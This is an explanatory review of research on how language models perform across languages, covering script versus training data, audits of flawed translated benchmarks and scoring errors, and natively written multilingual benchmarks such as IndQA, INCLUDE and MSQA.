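A wug test measures whether someone can apply a grammatical rule to a word they have never seen. In the original, a child saw a picture of a "wug", then a picture of two, and had to say "wugs". In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave six models and 160 people 30 invented nouns in Catalan, English, Greek or Spanish and asked for the plurals. Their complexity score combines how many distinctions a language's grammar requires with how much it marks them with endings and other attached pieces. The model ranking leaves out BERT, an older model that failed almost completely in every language.

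| Language | Complexity | Speakers | Human accuracy | Models' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.29 | 1.5 billion | 84.8% | 2 |
| Spanish | 0.41 | 488 million | 95.7% | 1 |
| Catalan | 0.42 | 8 million | 90.9% | 4 |
| Greek | 0.49 | 12 million | 94.8% | 3 |

A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its complexity did. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 277.9 for number of speakers and 290.7 for complexity. The most persuasive comparison is between Spanish and Catalan, which are almost equally complex. The models did significantly better in Spanish, where four of them got every plural right.

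But four languages are too few to establish a general pattern. The best-fitting equation used the number of speakers, grammatical complexity and an interaction between them. Including the constant, it had four coefficients, which is enough to match almost any set of four averages exactly. The equation is therefore very weak evidence for its surprising implication that complex grammar helps when two languages have the same number of speakers.

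Spelling also affected the results. The plural of the invented Catalan noun *fronja* is *fronges*, because Catalan normally writes the *j* sound as *g* before *e*. People and models often wrote *fronjes*, which counted as wrong even though it has the right ending. English had a different problem. For nouns such as *sungus*, both people and models tended to write *sungi*, by analogy with words like *fungus*. English speakers did worst of the four groups, so the English questions were probably harder.

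These results are consistent with the review by Shani and colleagues, which concluded that inherent difficulty is rarely the main cause of gaps between languages. But forming plurals is a small part of grammar, so a language that is easy on this test could be hard on another.

### Whether script has its own effect

The same research group found a different pattern when it tested comprehension. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used 40 short scenarios in 12 languages. In one, John deceives Mary and "Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers adapted the scenarios from English, and 40 people per language answered the questions as a baseline. The table gives estimated accuracy in per cent for eight of the languages.

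| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

People scored between 94% and 98% in all 12 languages, while GPT-4o's scores ranged from 59% to 94%. English was not the best language for any model, although it makes up 41% of Common Crawl in Burkert and colleagues' table and Spanish makes up less than 5%. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenisers may suit some languages better than others, but did not test this.

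Moskvina and colleagues found that the number of speakers mattered much more for languages in non-Latin scripts. For GPT-4o, the coefficient for speakers was 0.6 in non-Latin scripts and 0.05 in Latin script, and the other two models also had a much steeper slope in non-Latin scripts. They conclude that a language in a non-Latin script needs far more text than one in Latin script to reach the same accuracy.

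That conclusion depends on only five languages with non-Latin scripts: Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Russian. Greek has the fewest speakers of the five, and its scores are low. The smallest language in Latin script is Catalan, and a model can probably apply much of what it learned from Spanish text to it because the two languages are so similar. Greek has no such close relative, so the difference in slopes could come partly from Catalan's relatives rather than its alphabet.

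The regression adjusts for each language's distance from Spanish, but this adjustment is partly circular because Moskvina and colleagues chose Spanish for its high scores. The regression also counts every answer as separate evidence, so its *p*-values, which are below 0.001, exaggerate how much 12 languages can show.

A shortage of text does not easily explain the low scores in Japanese. Japanese makes up 5.7% of Common Crawl, more than Spanish, yet every model scored lowest in it. Its mixed script, its grammar or something about the adapted sentences could be responsible. A non-Latin script does not always lower scores, since Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well in Russian as in Spanish.

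Whether script matters may depend on what a question requires. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. They asked each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of several others. They then fitted a straight line through zero:

accuracy in the other languages = *m* × accuracy in the source language

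The slope *m*, multiplied by 100 in the table, measures how well ability transfers. A value of 80 means a model that always answers a question correctly in the source language should get it right about 80% of the time in the other languages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Same script as the source | Different script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | Recall of facts | 79.1 | 61.7 |
| MGSMv2 | School mathematics | 89.6 | 89.1 |
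| MMLU-ProX-Lite | Knowledge and reasoning | 79.0 | 80.9 |

Script made a clear difference only on ECLeKTic, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in just one language. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that a model has to connect a name in one language with the same name in another. This is probably easier when the spelling is similar. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so matching names hardly matters. Languages that share a script are also more often related, so relatedness could account for some of the 17-point difference.

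Dual-script tests such as TUMLU avoid this problem by keeping the language the same, but they do not separate script from data either.

### Why a regression may not separate the causes

Suppose that a researcher tests one model in four languages, with these invented results:

| Language | Script | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Latin | 100 GB | 80% |
| B | Latin | 100 GB | 80% |
| C | Other | 1 GB | 50% |
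| D | Other | 1 GB | 50% |

The base-10 logarithm of the amount of text is 2 for A and B and 0 for C and D. Three very different equations fit the scores perfectly:

- score = 50 + 15 × log(text)
- score = 50 + 30 × Latin
- score = 50 + 10 × log(text) + 10 × Latin

In the first equation, data accounts for the whole gap. In the second, script accounts for all of it, and in the third, data accounts for two thirds. No statistical method can distinguish between them, because every language with more text also uses Latin script. Adding more benchmark questions or models would not help.

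Testing a fifth language that has Latin script but only 1 GB of text would distinguish between the three equations, which predict scores of 50%, 80% and 60% for it.

Real samples are rarely this extreme, but the answer still depends heavily on the few languages that break the pattern, such as Fijian, Quechua and Guarani, which use Latin script but have very little text. Their scores of about 0.3 in M-GATE suggest that Latin script does little for a language with so little text. AfroBench supports this, since its languages nearly all use Latin script and still score 19 to 40 points below English. These languages also differ from English in family and grammar, so the comparison is clearer evidence against script as the explanation than it is for training data.

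Languages with plenty of training text in a non-Latin script could show how much script matters on its own. The evidence from these languages conflicts, since GPT-4o scored 89% in Chinese and 59% in Japanese on the same comprehension test. Scarce training data seems the best explanation for most of the large gaps between languages. Script probably adds a smaller effect that varies by task, and grammar has the weakest case of the three as a major cause.

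### Poor measures of data and unequal tests

Few companies disclose how much training text they used in each language, so researchers rely on substitutes. Pantelidou and colleagues and Moskvina and colleagues both used the number of speakers, but a language with more speakers can have less web text. In Burkert and colleagues' table, Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, while Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and makes up 0.038%, because much of the Philippine internet is in English.

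A poor measure of training data can make script look more important than it is. If speaker numbers capture only part of the difference in training text between languages, the regression may attribute some of the rest to script, because script and the amount of training text tend to be correlated.

Burkert and colleagues warn that Common Crawl shares are probably too low for several languages in non-Latin scripts, because the program that identifies languages undercounts them. An undercounted language would seem to score well for the amount of text it has, which could hide a disadvantage of its script.

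A test can also be harder in one language than in another. M-GATE includes a second test, in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Linguists wrote separate sentences for each language, and Burkert and colleagues kept the ones that the most models got wrong. Most models did better than chance in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, but essentially all were at or below chance in Japanese and Polish. The Japanese sentences may have been harder, so these results don't show that models handle Kinyarwanda grammar better than Japanese grammar. For that reason, Burkert and colleagues advise against comparing languages on this test.

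AfroBench has a related problem outside its core of 14 languages. About 60% of its languages appear in fewer than five datasets, so a language's average score depends partly on which tests exist for it.

Human baselines help to reveal such differences, as with the English plurals, but they are less informative when nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. In Moskvina and colleagues' study, people's scores show that the Japanese sentences were clear, but not that they should be as easy for a model as the Spanish ones.

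### Eight Belarusian tasks after two years

Another approach keeps the language and tasks fixed and changes the model. In 2023, a contributor added eight Belarusian tasks to Evals, OpenAI's public collection of tests, which accepted only tasks difficult for the models of the time. *Tracking the evolution of LLM capabilities for Belarusian with OpenAI Evals* (Poritski, Volchek and colleagues, 2026) tests models available in 2025 on these tasks and on new questions of the same kinds, written in case newer models had seen the originals in training. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new questions. The "simple program" is a single line of code, such as one that always answers "yes".

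| Task | GPT-3.5 | Best newer model | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert number words to digits | 35 | 100 | near 0 |
| Count syllables | 66 | 98 | 100 |
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 53 | 92 | 50 |
| Translate into Russian and back | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Complete a pattern of word endings | 34 | 87 | near 0 |
| Convert between the two spelling standards | 26 | 83 | near 0 |
| Tell real words from invented or misspelt ones | 54 | 81 | 50 |
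| Translate two English words so that they rhyme | 50 | 78 | 50 |

Belarusian grammar and Cyrillic script did not change in those two years, so neither made GPT-3.5's low scores unavoidable. But progress was uneven. The 81% for recognising real words came from o4-mini, a model that reasons before answering. No general-purpose model scored above 61%, and these models often accepted common misspellings as correct.

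The spelling results also fit a shortage of training data. Every model was better at converting Taraškievica, the less common standard, into the official spelling than at doing the reverse. Poritski and colleagues suggest that models have seen much less text in Taraškievica.

The translation scores are harder to interpret. The sentences were designed so that a word-for-word translation into Russian and back would return the original, and only an identical sentence counted as correct. GPT-4.1 essentially preserved the meanings but scored 3% because it replaced words with synonyms, often ones closer to Russian. A jump from 12% to 88% on this task may therefore reflect a change in translation style as much as in knowledge of Belarusian.

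The study had no equivalent tasks in Russian or English, so it cannot show whether scores in Belarusian have caught up with those in other languages. Models may have improved just as much in Russian and English.

### How far the gap has narrowed by 2026

Score differences can be misleading about progress. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, the average gap between English and other languages was 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest. The smallest model's gap was narrower because it got few questions right even in English, so its scores had little room to fall in other languages. Bajpai and colleagues' slope rose from 58.4 for the smallest model to 77.2 for the largest, so the largest model transferred more of its ability.

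By this measure, transfer is nearly complete on some reasoning tests. The median slope rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on MGSMv2, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Some of this increase could come from models having seen the questions in training. Bajpai and colleagues found no comparable improvement in recalling facts across languages, but note that a model with web search can often look up such facts.

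Translation has improved most in the languages with the least text, but a large gap remains. Across the models in M-GATE, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the trend for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the earliest releases to 0.51 for the latest. For high-resource languages, it rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in the low-resource languages, still below the average new model's score in high-resource languages.

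Differences between models are much larger in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated texts through sequences of languages and back into English. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, similarly found that large open models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages but fell behind in lower-resource ones.

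AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are also less reliable when working in a language other than English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages when allowed three attempts, a gap of 9.1 points. The gap was 14.0 points with a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. The model could often do the task in the other language, but less consistently.

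## Audits of translated and machine-made benchmarks

Most comparisons between languages use translated questions and count every wrong answer against the model. But a bad translation can leave a question with no right answer, or with an answer key that is no longer correct. Researchers have looked for these errors by reading translated tests item by item, and by giving models two translations of the same test. They have also checked tests that a language model wrote from scratch.

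### How errors enter a translated test

The most damaging errors change a question's meaning but leave the answer key unchanged. Several examples come from MGSM, a set of 250 English school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) checked MGSM after noticing that strong models did surprisingly badly in French. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated with DeepL into 20 European Union languages.

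| Test | Language | English | Meaning of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | German | girls who are not in the scouts | girls who are in the scouts |
| MGSM | German | costs 5 less | costs 5 times less |
| EU20 (mathematics) | Slovenian | feet, cubic feet | metres, cubic metres |
| EU20 (science) | Danish | shorter distance | shorter time |

Other errors come from choosing the wrong sense of a word. One Belebele question has only places as options, and the right answer is Turkey, but the Icelandic version translates it as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* and suspect that some translators used machine translation, although Belebele's creators say that none did. Scientific terms also cause errors. One machine translation of a biology question turned "bi-flagellate" into *tvíflagella*, which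 is not an Icelandic word, and another left the term in English.

Translation can make two answer options identical or change what an option means. MMLU, a widely used English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, includes questions on whether two actions are morally wrong, with options such as "Not wrong, Wrong". Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *LAG-MMLU* that a Latvian translation turned this option into "Not wrong, Not wrong", which is already one of the other options. In EU20's French version, "Wrong" became *Faux*, which describes a false statement rather than an immoral action.

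Answer options often become ungrammatical when a program translates them separately from the question. Latvian and Estonian nouns and adjectives change their endings with their role in the sentence, but a program given only the option usually produces the dictionary form. For example, one MMLU question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492. The program translated the option "calm" as *Mierīgs*, and a native speaker had to change it to *Mierīgu* to fit the question.

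An ungrammatical ending does little harm if all the options have one, but if only one option fits, a model can find the answer from grammar alone. WinoGrande, an English test of common sense, is especially vulnerable. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two nouns that could fill it. In one, a girl on a date eats fewer beans than meat because the _ "made her full". English *made* goes with either noun. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, found that a machine translation used *tegi*, a singular verb, which rules out the plural "beans" and leaves only "meat". Their human translator avoided this by writing the equivalent of "she became full from the _".

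Grammatical gender can have the same effect, as *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out. To translate "The key would not go into the padlock because the _ was rusty" into Spanish, the translator has to choose between the feminine *oxidada* and the masculine *oxidado* for "rusty". "Key" (*llave*) is feminine and "padlock" (*candado*) is masculine, so either choice reveals which noun belongs in the blank.

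Some faults in translated benchmarks come from the English originals. A science question in EU20 has "terrestrial plants" where the author must have meant "planets", and the German translation repeats the error. Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of the 1,767 items in WinoGrande's test set were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of MGSM's 250 English problems.

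An accurate translation may still ask about things that the language's speakers have little reason to know. One question in the Icelandic tests is about what causes low rainfall in Nevada. The answer to the Columbus question is "blue", from an English nursery rhyme in which Columbus sails "the ocean blue". Translators can adapt such content. Ojastu and colleagues, for example, replaced a cactus in the desert with a juniper on an Estonian island. Automatic adaptation is riskier. In an Icelandic question about the process for reducing bacteria in milk, a program that was apparently replacing foreign surnames changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson.

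### How common the errors are

Ingimundarson and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks for Icelandic. They took a random 10% of each, up to 250 items, and three of them labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Flawed" meant errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary. "Severely flawed" covered wrong answers and obviously poor machine translation. The table gives the results for six of the tests. ARC is a set of American school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short scene, and MultiWikiQA is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

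| Test | Origin of the Icelandic text | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation | 109 | None severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 250 | Less than half valid |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | Less than 10% valid |
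| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | None valid |

Human work was clearly better, but the two ARC versions show that the same translation model can give very different results. Human correction also helps. Another Wikipedia-based test, for which GPT-4o wrote the questions and people corrected them, was much better than the uncorrected MultiWikiQA. In one MultiWikiQA item, the question is which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, but he does not appear in the accompanying article and has no connection to the couple in the answer.

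Tests made from human writing also had faults. ScaLA, a grammar test, takes real sentences and makes "incorrect" ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. Sometimes the sentence is still correct without the deleted word. Many of the original sentences come from transcripts of parliamentary speeches, and some are labelled grammatical despite having the note "Speaker rings" in the middle.

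These figures measure the quality of the text, not the share of questions a model cannot answer, since models can often understand clumsy Icelandic. The annotators also knew which tests were machine-made, which may have made them stricter. The three annotators agreed little on how bad the HellaSwag items were, but none of them called any item valid. The effect on published Icelandic rankings is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Miðeind, an Icelandic company, leaves HellaSwag off its leaderboard, and the European project EuroEval appears not to publish results for its machine-made Icelandic tests.

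Results for Turkish fit a simple division between human and machine translation less well. *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Cengiz, Sever and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 random items from each of 17 datasets. Three people judged each item on six criteria: a correct answer, grammar, coherence, fluency, technical terms and fit with Turkish culture. A dataset passed if at least 90% of its sampled items met every criterion, by majority vote.

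Five of the 17 datasets passed. One of these was MMLU-Pro-TR, which Gemini 1.5 Pro translated with human oversight. Four datasets translated by people failed, including Belebele. Two datasets fell below 90% on all six criteria. The criterion for technical terms was the only one that more than 80% of the datasets met.

The pass mark is strict, but with 100 items, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so some datasets could have passed or failed by chance. Failing also doesn't always mean a dataset is flawed. A collection of Turkish tweets did very badly on grammar, but it tests whether models can recognise offensive tweets, so it should contain the kind of Turkish that people tweet.

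Cengiz and colleagues also used three language models as judges. The models' majority verdict matched the human one less than 80% of the time on every criterion except technical terms. On whether MMLU-Pro-TR suited Turkish culture, the two verdicts matched on only 16% of items. A developer who relied on the models to audit the test would therefore have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the human annotators.

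### How far bad translations move scores

Ojastu and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of human and machine translation. A translation student, working with a professional, translated all of WinoGrande's test items into Estonian, adapted 53 to Estonian culture and repaired the 89 faulty ones. OpenAI models translated the test twice, once with a short prompt and once with detailed instructions and examples based on the problems in the first attempt. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models in per cent, where guessing would score 50%.

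| Models | English | Human translation | Machine, short prompt | Machine, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 88.2 | 87.8 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Four larger open models | 80.3 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Three small open models | 55.7 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

With the human translation, the proprietary models did almost as well in Estonian as in English. With either machine translation, they seemed about 7 points worse. The detailed prompt barely helped, although writing it required expert knowledge of both Estonian and the test.

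The human translation also repaired faults in the English, which gave it an advantage. To remove this effect, Ojastu and colleagues looked separately at the 1,617 items that nobody had repaired or culturally adapted, leaving out eight that their annotators found ambiguous. On these, the larger open models averaged 81.3% in English, 74.7% in the human translation and 70.7% in the machine translation with the detailed prompt. These models were weaker in Estonian by 6.6 points, and machine translation made the gap look 4 points wider.

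The translator found that the detailed-prompt version had changed the meaning of 191 of these items. In one, a cat that a dog had bitten became a cat that bit a dog. The short-prompt version had changed the meaning of 246. The larger open models scored 11.8 points lower on those 246 items than on the human translations of the same items. They also scored 3.3 points lower on the other 1,371, whose meaning was unchanged. These items account for about 60% of the total loss because there are so many more of them. Awkward wording and bad grammar are likely causes of their share of the loss, so a reviewer who checks only for mistranslations would miss much of the problem.

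Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of translation errors in more languages without making a second translation. They had language models mark the errors in EU20, then used a regression to compare accuracy on items with and without errors. The regression controlled for faults in the original item and for whether the model had answered the English version correctly. A translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points on the affected items. If a fifth of a test had errors, the overall score would therefore fall by about 1.2 to 1.6 points.

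The regression depends on how well the models found the errors. To check this, professional linguists marked the errors in 225 items in nine languages. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.55 against their markings, where 1 is a perfect match. If the models' mistakes were random, they would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Translation and scoring errors can together make a small gap between languages look large. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Part of the difference came from a scoring program that deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point. It read *2.000*, a common way of writing two thousand in French and German texts, as 2, and a price of *18,00* as 1800. Peter and colleagues found that handling French number formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by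 another 8.4. The English score rose by 2 points, which left a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the scoring program did not match to the digits 0–9 in the answer key. The model's score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the corrections.

The corrected MGSM probably slightly understates the remaining gap. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and repeated the process or reworded the questions if the models still failed. This repairs bad questions, but it could also make a good question easier if models had failed it because of weak language skills. The scoring correction does not have this problem, and it accounts for more than half of the improvement in French.

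Some gaps remained on the corrected test, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.6% in English but 81.2% in Swahili. The finding that language hardly matters therefore applies to the strongest models on fairly easy mathematics, not to every model.

For LAG-MMLU, Etori and colleagues had a native speaker correct a machine translation of 500 MMLU questions into Latvian. A native Giriama speaker translated the same questions into Giriama, a Bantu language of coastal Kenya. They made both an edited and an unedited Latvian version but report only one Latvian score for each model and setting, so the results can't show how much the editing changes a score. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

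| Model | English | Latvian | Giriama |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8 | 78.2 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 70.7 | 49.8 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 49.3 | 35.6 |

Etori and colleagues say that mistranslations such as "Not wrong, Not wrong" remained after editing and widened the gap between English and Latvian error rates by 2%, which is small compared with most of the differences in the table. Another problem with the Giriama scores is that the language has no established equivalents for many technical terms. For example, the translation of a geography question keeps the English word *relict*, so even a fluent speaker might not understand the question.

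### When rankings survive

Machine translation lowered the Estonian scores by similar amounts for models of similar strength, so it hardly changed their order. All 12 models ranked in the same order on the short-prompt translation as on the human translation. With the detailed prompt, only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed places, and they had been 0.3 points apart. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that without translation errors, EU20 scores would rise but rankings would mostly stay the same.

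A machine-translated test can therefore be good enough for choosing a model for Estonian, but not for measuring how much worse that model is in Estonian than in English. English rankings are less reliable for choosing a model. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 83.4% in English, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, but fell behind both on the human Estonian translation, where it scored 71.4%.

Rankings are also less stable when models have similar scores. On LAG-MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of eight models in English and sixth in Giriama. But the models ranked second to sixth in Giriama spanned only 5 points, and each score had a margin of error of more than 4 points.

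### Questions about another culture

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would largely test American knowledge in some subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of the English questions in MMLU, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and of the questions that needed knowledge of Western culture, 73.9% concerned the United States.

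The share of culturally specific questions was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Every question in the moral scenarios section counted as culturally specific because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

Singh and colleagues built a version of MMLU in 42 languages. It combines existing professional translations with Google Translate output, which professionals and volunteers corrected for some languages. The reviewers changed 36.9% of the samples they checked. Some of these changes only made the text more fluent, and professionals had more time than volunteers to make changes, so the figure is not an error rate.

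The 14 models tested generally did better on culturally specific questions than on the rest. The large open models averaged 66.8% on the cultural questions and 61.6% on the others. Singh and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, because the cultural questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while the others include more science and medicine. In a smaller version of the benchmark with 200 questions of each kind, models did worse on the cultural ones.

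Rankings also changed more on the cultural questions, with an average of 5.7 rank changes per language relative to the full set of 2,850 questions, compared with 3.4 on the others. Part of this difference is expected because the other questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. A ranking based on the 792 cultural questions is also less precise. The smaller version has equal numbers of both kinds of question, and rankings were still less stable on its cultural questions, especially in low-resource languages.

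The questions about American law in translated MMLU have some use, since someone in Lagos may well want to ask about it in Yoruba. But a model could answer all of them correctly and be unable to answer any about Nigerian law, so a high score is weak evidence that the model would be useful to Yoruba speakers. Native benchmarks can test that directly.

### Scores that are too high

Most of the faults described so far lower scores outside English, but some raise them. Grammatical clues like the one in the "beans" sentence let a model answer without understanding the situation. Multiple choice also hides damage to the questions. On the Estonian items whose meaning had changed, the larger open models still chose the expected answer about 66% of the time, partly because guessing would get half of them right.

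Models can also score higher on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. Singh and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the culturally specific questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translations in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translations in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the models' Yoruba training data was machine-translated. Machine translation may also stay closer to the English wording, which would help a model that is far better at English than Yoruba. In either case, the score would overstate how well the model handles the Yoruba that people write.

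A benchmark is contaminated when its questions were in a model's training data, so the model may remember the answers. With a translated benchmark, the model could have seen the translation itself or could recognise a question it had memorised in English. These audits offer little direct evidence of contamination. Cengiz and colleagues, who examined translated benchmarks in Turkish, cite an earlier multilingual study, MEGA, that found signs of contamination in some of them. Finding a test in the training data does not show how much it raised the model's score.

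The faulty WinoGrande items provide an indirect check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the English answer key would score close to 100% even on the 89 items that were ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer. The four larger open models averaged 56.5% on these items, little better than guessing. They therefore show no sign of having memorised the key, so memorisation probably does not explain why they did better in English than in Estonian.

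The same reasoning gives a less reassuring result for MGSM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only three of the original English problems wrong (a score of 98.8%), so it must have given the expected answer to at least 19 of the 22 problems that Peter and colleagues later reworded. It may have guessed the intended meaning, since some of the problems were only slightly unclear. It may also have seen the problems before, because they come from GSM8K, a well-known English benchmark. Memorised answers would probably help most in English, which would widen the gap with other languages even if the model reasoned equally well in all of them.

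### What developers report

Two of the audited tests also appear in developers' own reports. Singh and colleagues trace MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU into 14 languages, to OpenAI's 2024 documentation for its o1 model. Peter and colleagues list Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among the models whose developers have reported MGSM results.

Both tests include few low-resource languages, meaning languages with little available text. Only Swahili and Yoruba among MMMLU's 14 languages are low-resource by the classification that Singh and colleagues use. A model that scores 90% in the other 12 languages and 60% in these two would average 85.7%, which looks like a small drop from English across all the languages.

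An average can also hide a fault in the test. Gemma 3 27B's average of 84.4% over the ten translated languages of the original MGSM masked a problem with Bengali numerals. The model scored 45.2% in Bengali and at least 85.6% in every other language.

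## Evaluation designs proposed to correct these effects

To avoid the faults of translated benchmarks, researchers have proposed writing new questions in each language, using existing language examinations or dictionaries, or keeping the translations but analysing the results differently. Each design removes some causes of error and introduces others, and the costs vary greatly.

### Questions written in each language

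IndQA tests models on Indian culture and everyday life. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) reports that 261 experts from across India wrote its 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The models receive only the original wording, so a bad translation cannot lower their scores.

For each question, the experts also wrote an ideal answer and a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets. If a question's criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and third scores 70%. This grading is much more lenient than exact match, because an answer can use any wording or spelling that the second model can interpret.

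To keep the test difficult, OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. OpenAI warns that this may put its models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. It also warns against comparing scores between languages, because the questions differ from one language to another.

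The filter makes such comparisons even less informative. Suppose the models fail 20% of the draft questions in Hindi and 60% of those in Odia. Only the failed questions stay in the test, so the models will score low in both languages and the difference between them will disappear. Questions with faulty criteria are also more likely to stay in the test, because even a good answer can fail them. The experts' peer review should catch some of these. OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track one family of models over time, which suits the design better.

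Existing examinations are a cheaper source of native questions. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages and 15 scripts from school, university, professional and driving examinations. About 40% came from earlier benchmarks. For the rest, native speakers checked the extracted text against the original documents and corrected mistakes.

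Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as those on mathematics and physics. The rest depend at least partly on local law, culture or practice. These labels apply to whole examinations, so they can be wrong for individual questions. Running the full benchmark on GPT-4o with worked examples cost more than $1,000, so there are two smaller versions, with at most 550 and 250 questions per language.

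Examination boards write exams for different ages and purposes, so a model may score higher in Greek than in Persian only because the Greek exams were easier.

The language of the instructions can change the score. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, scored 52.4% with instructions in the language of the examination and 56.6% with English instructions. Naming the region in the English instructions raised its score to 60.0%. GPT-4o's score varied by only about one point. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to prompt models as local users would or in the way that gives the best results.

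*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,064 factual questions in 11 languages instead of multiple choice, each with one short answer that does not change over time. Native speakers took the facts from local sources, such as Japan's National Diet Library, and inspectors looked for further sources to confirm them. Three models then tried each question five times. People reviewed the questions that proved easy for the models rather than removing them automatically.

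The questions still differ in difficulty between languages. Chen and colleagues report that the Thai and Portuguese sets tend to have easier questions, while the Japanese set has more on history and belief systems. The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese, and some of that gap must come from the questions. The sets are also small, with 80 to 151 questions per language. A score near 50% on 84 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points.

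MSQA's main score also depends on how often a model declines to answer:

F = 2*CA* / (*C* + *A*)

Here *C* is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right, and *A* is the percentage it gets right among those it attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 38.8% of the questions and had a *C* of 39.5, an *A* of 64.5 and an F of 49.0. In Chinese its F was only 11.3, compared with 43.9 for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. The drop is probably due to more declined questions rather than lost knowledge about China. If the newer model was right on about 65% of the Chinese questions it attempted, an F of 11.3 means that it attempted only about a tenth of the Chinese questions.

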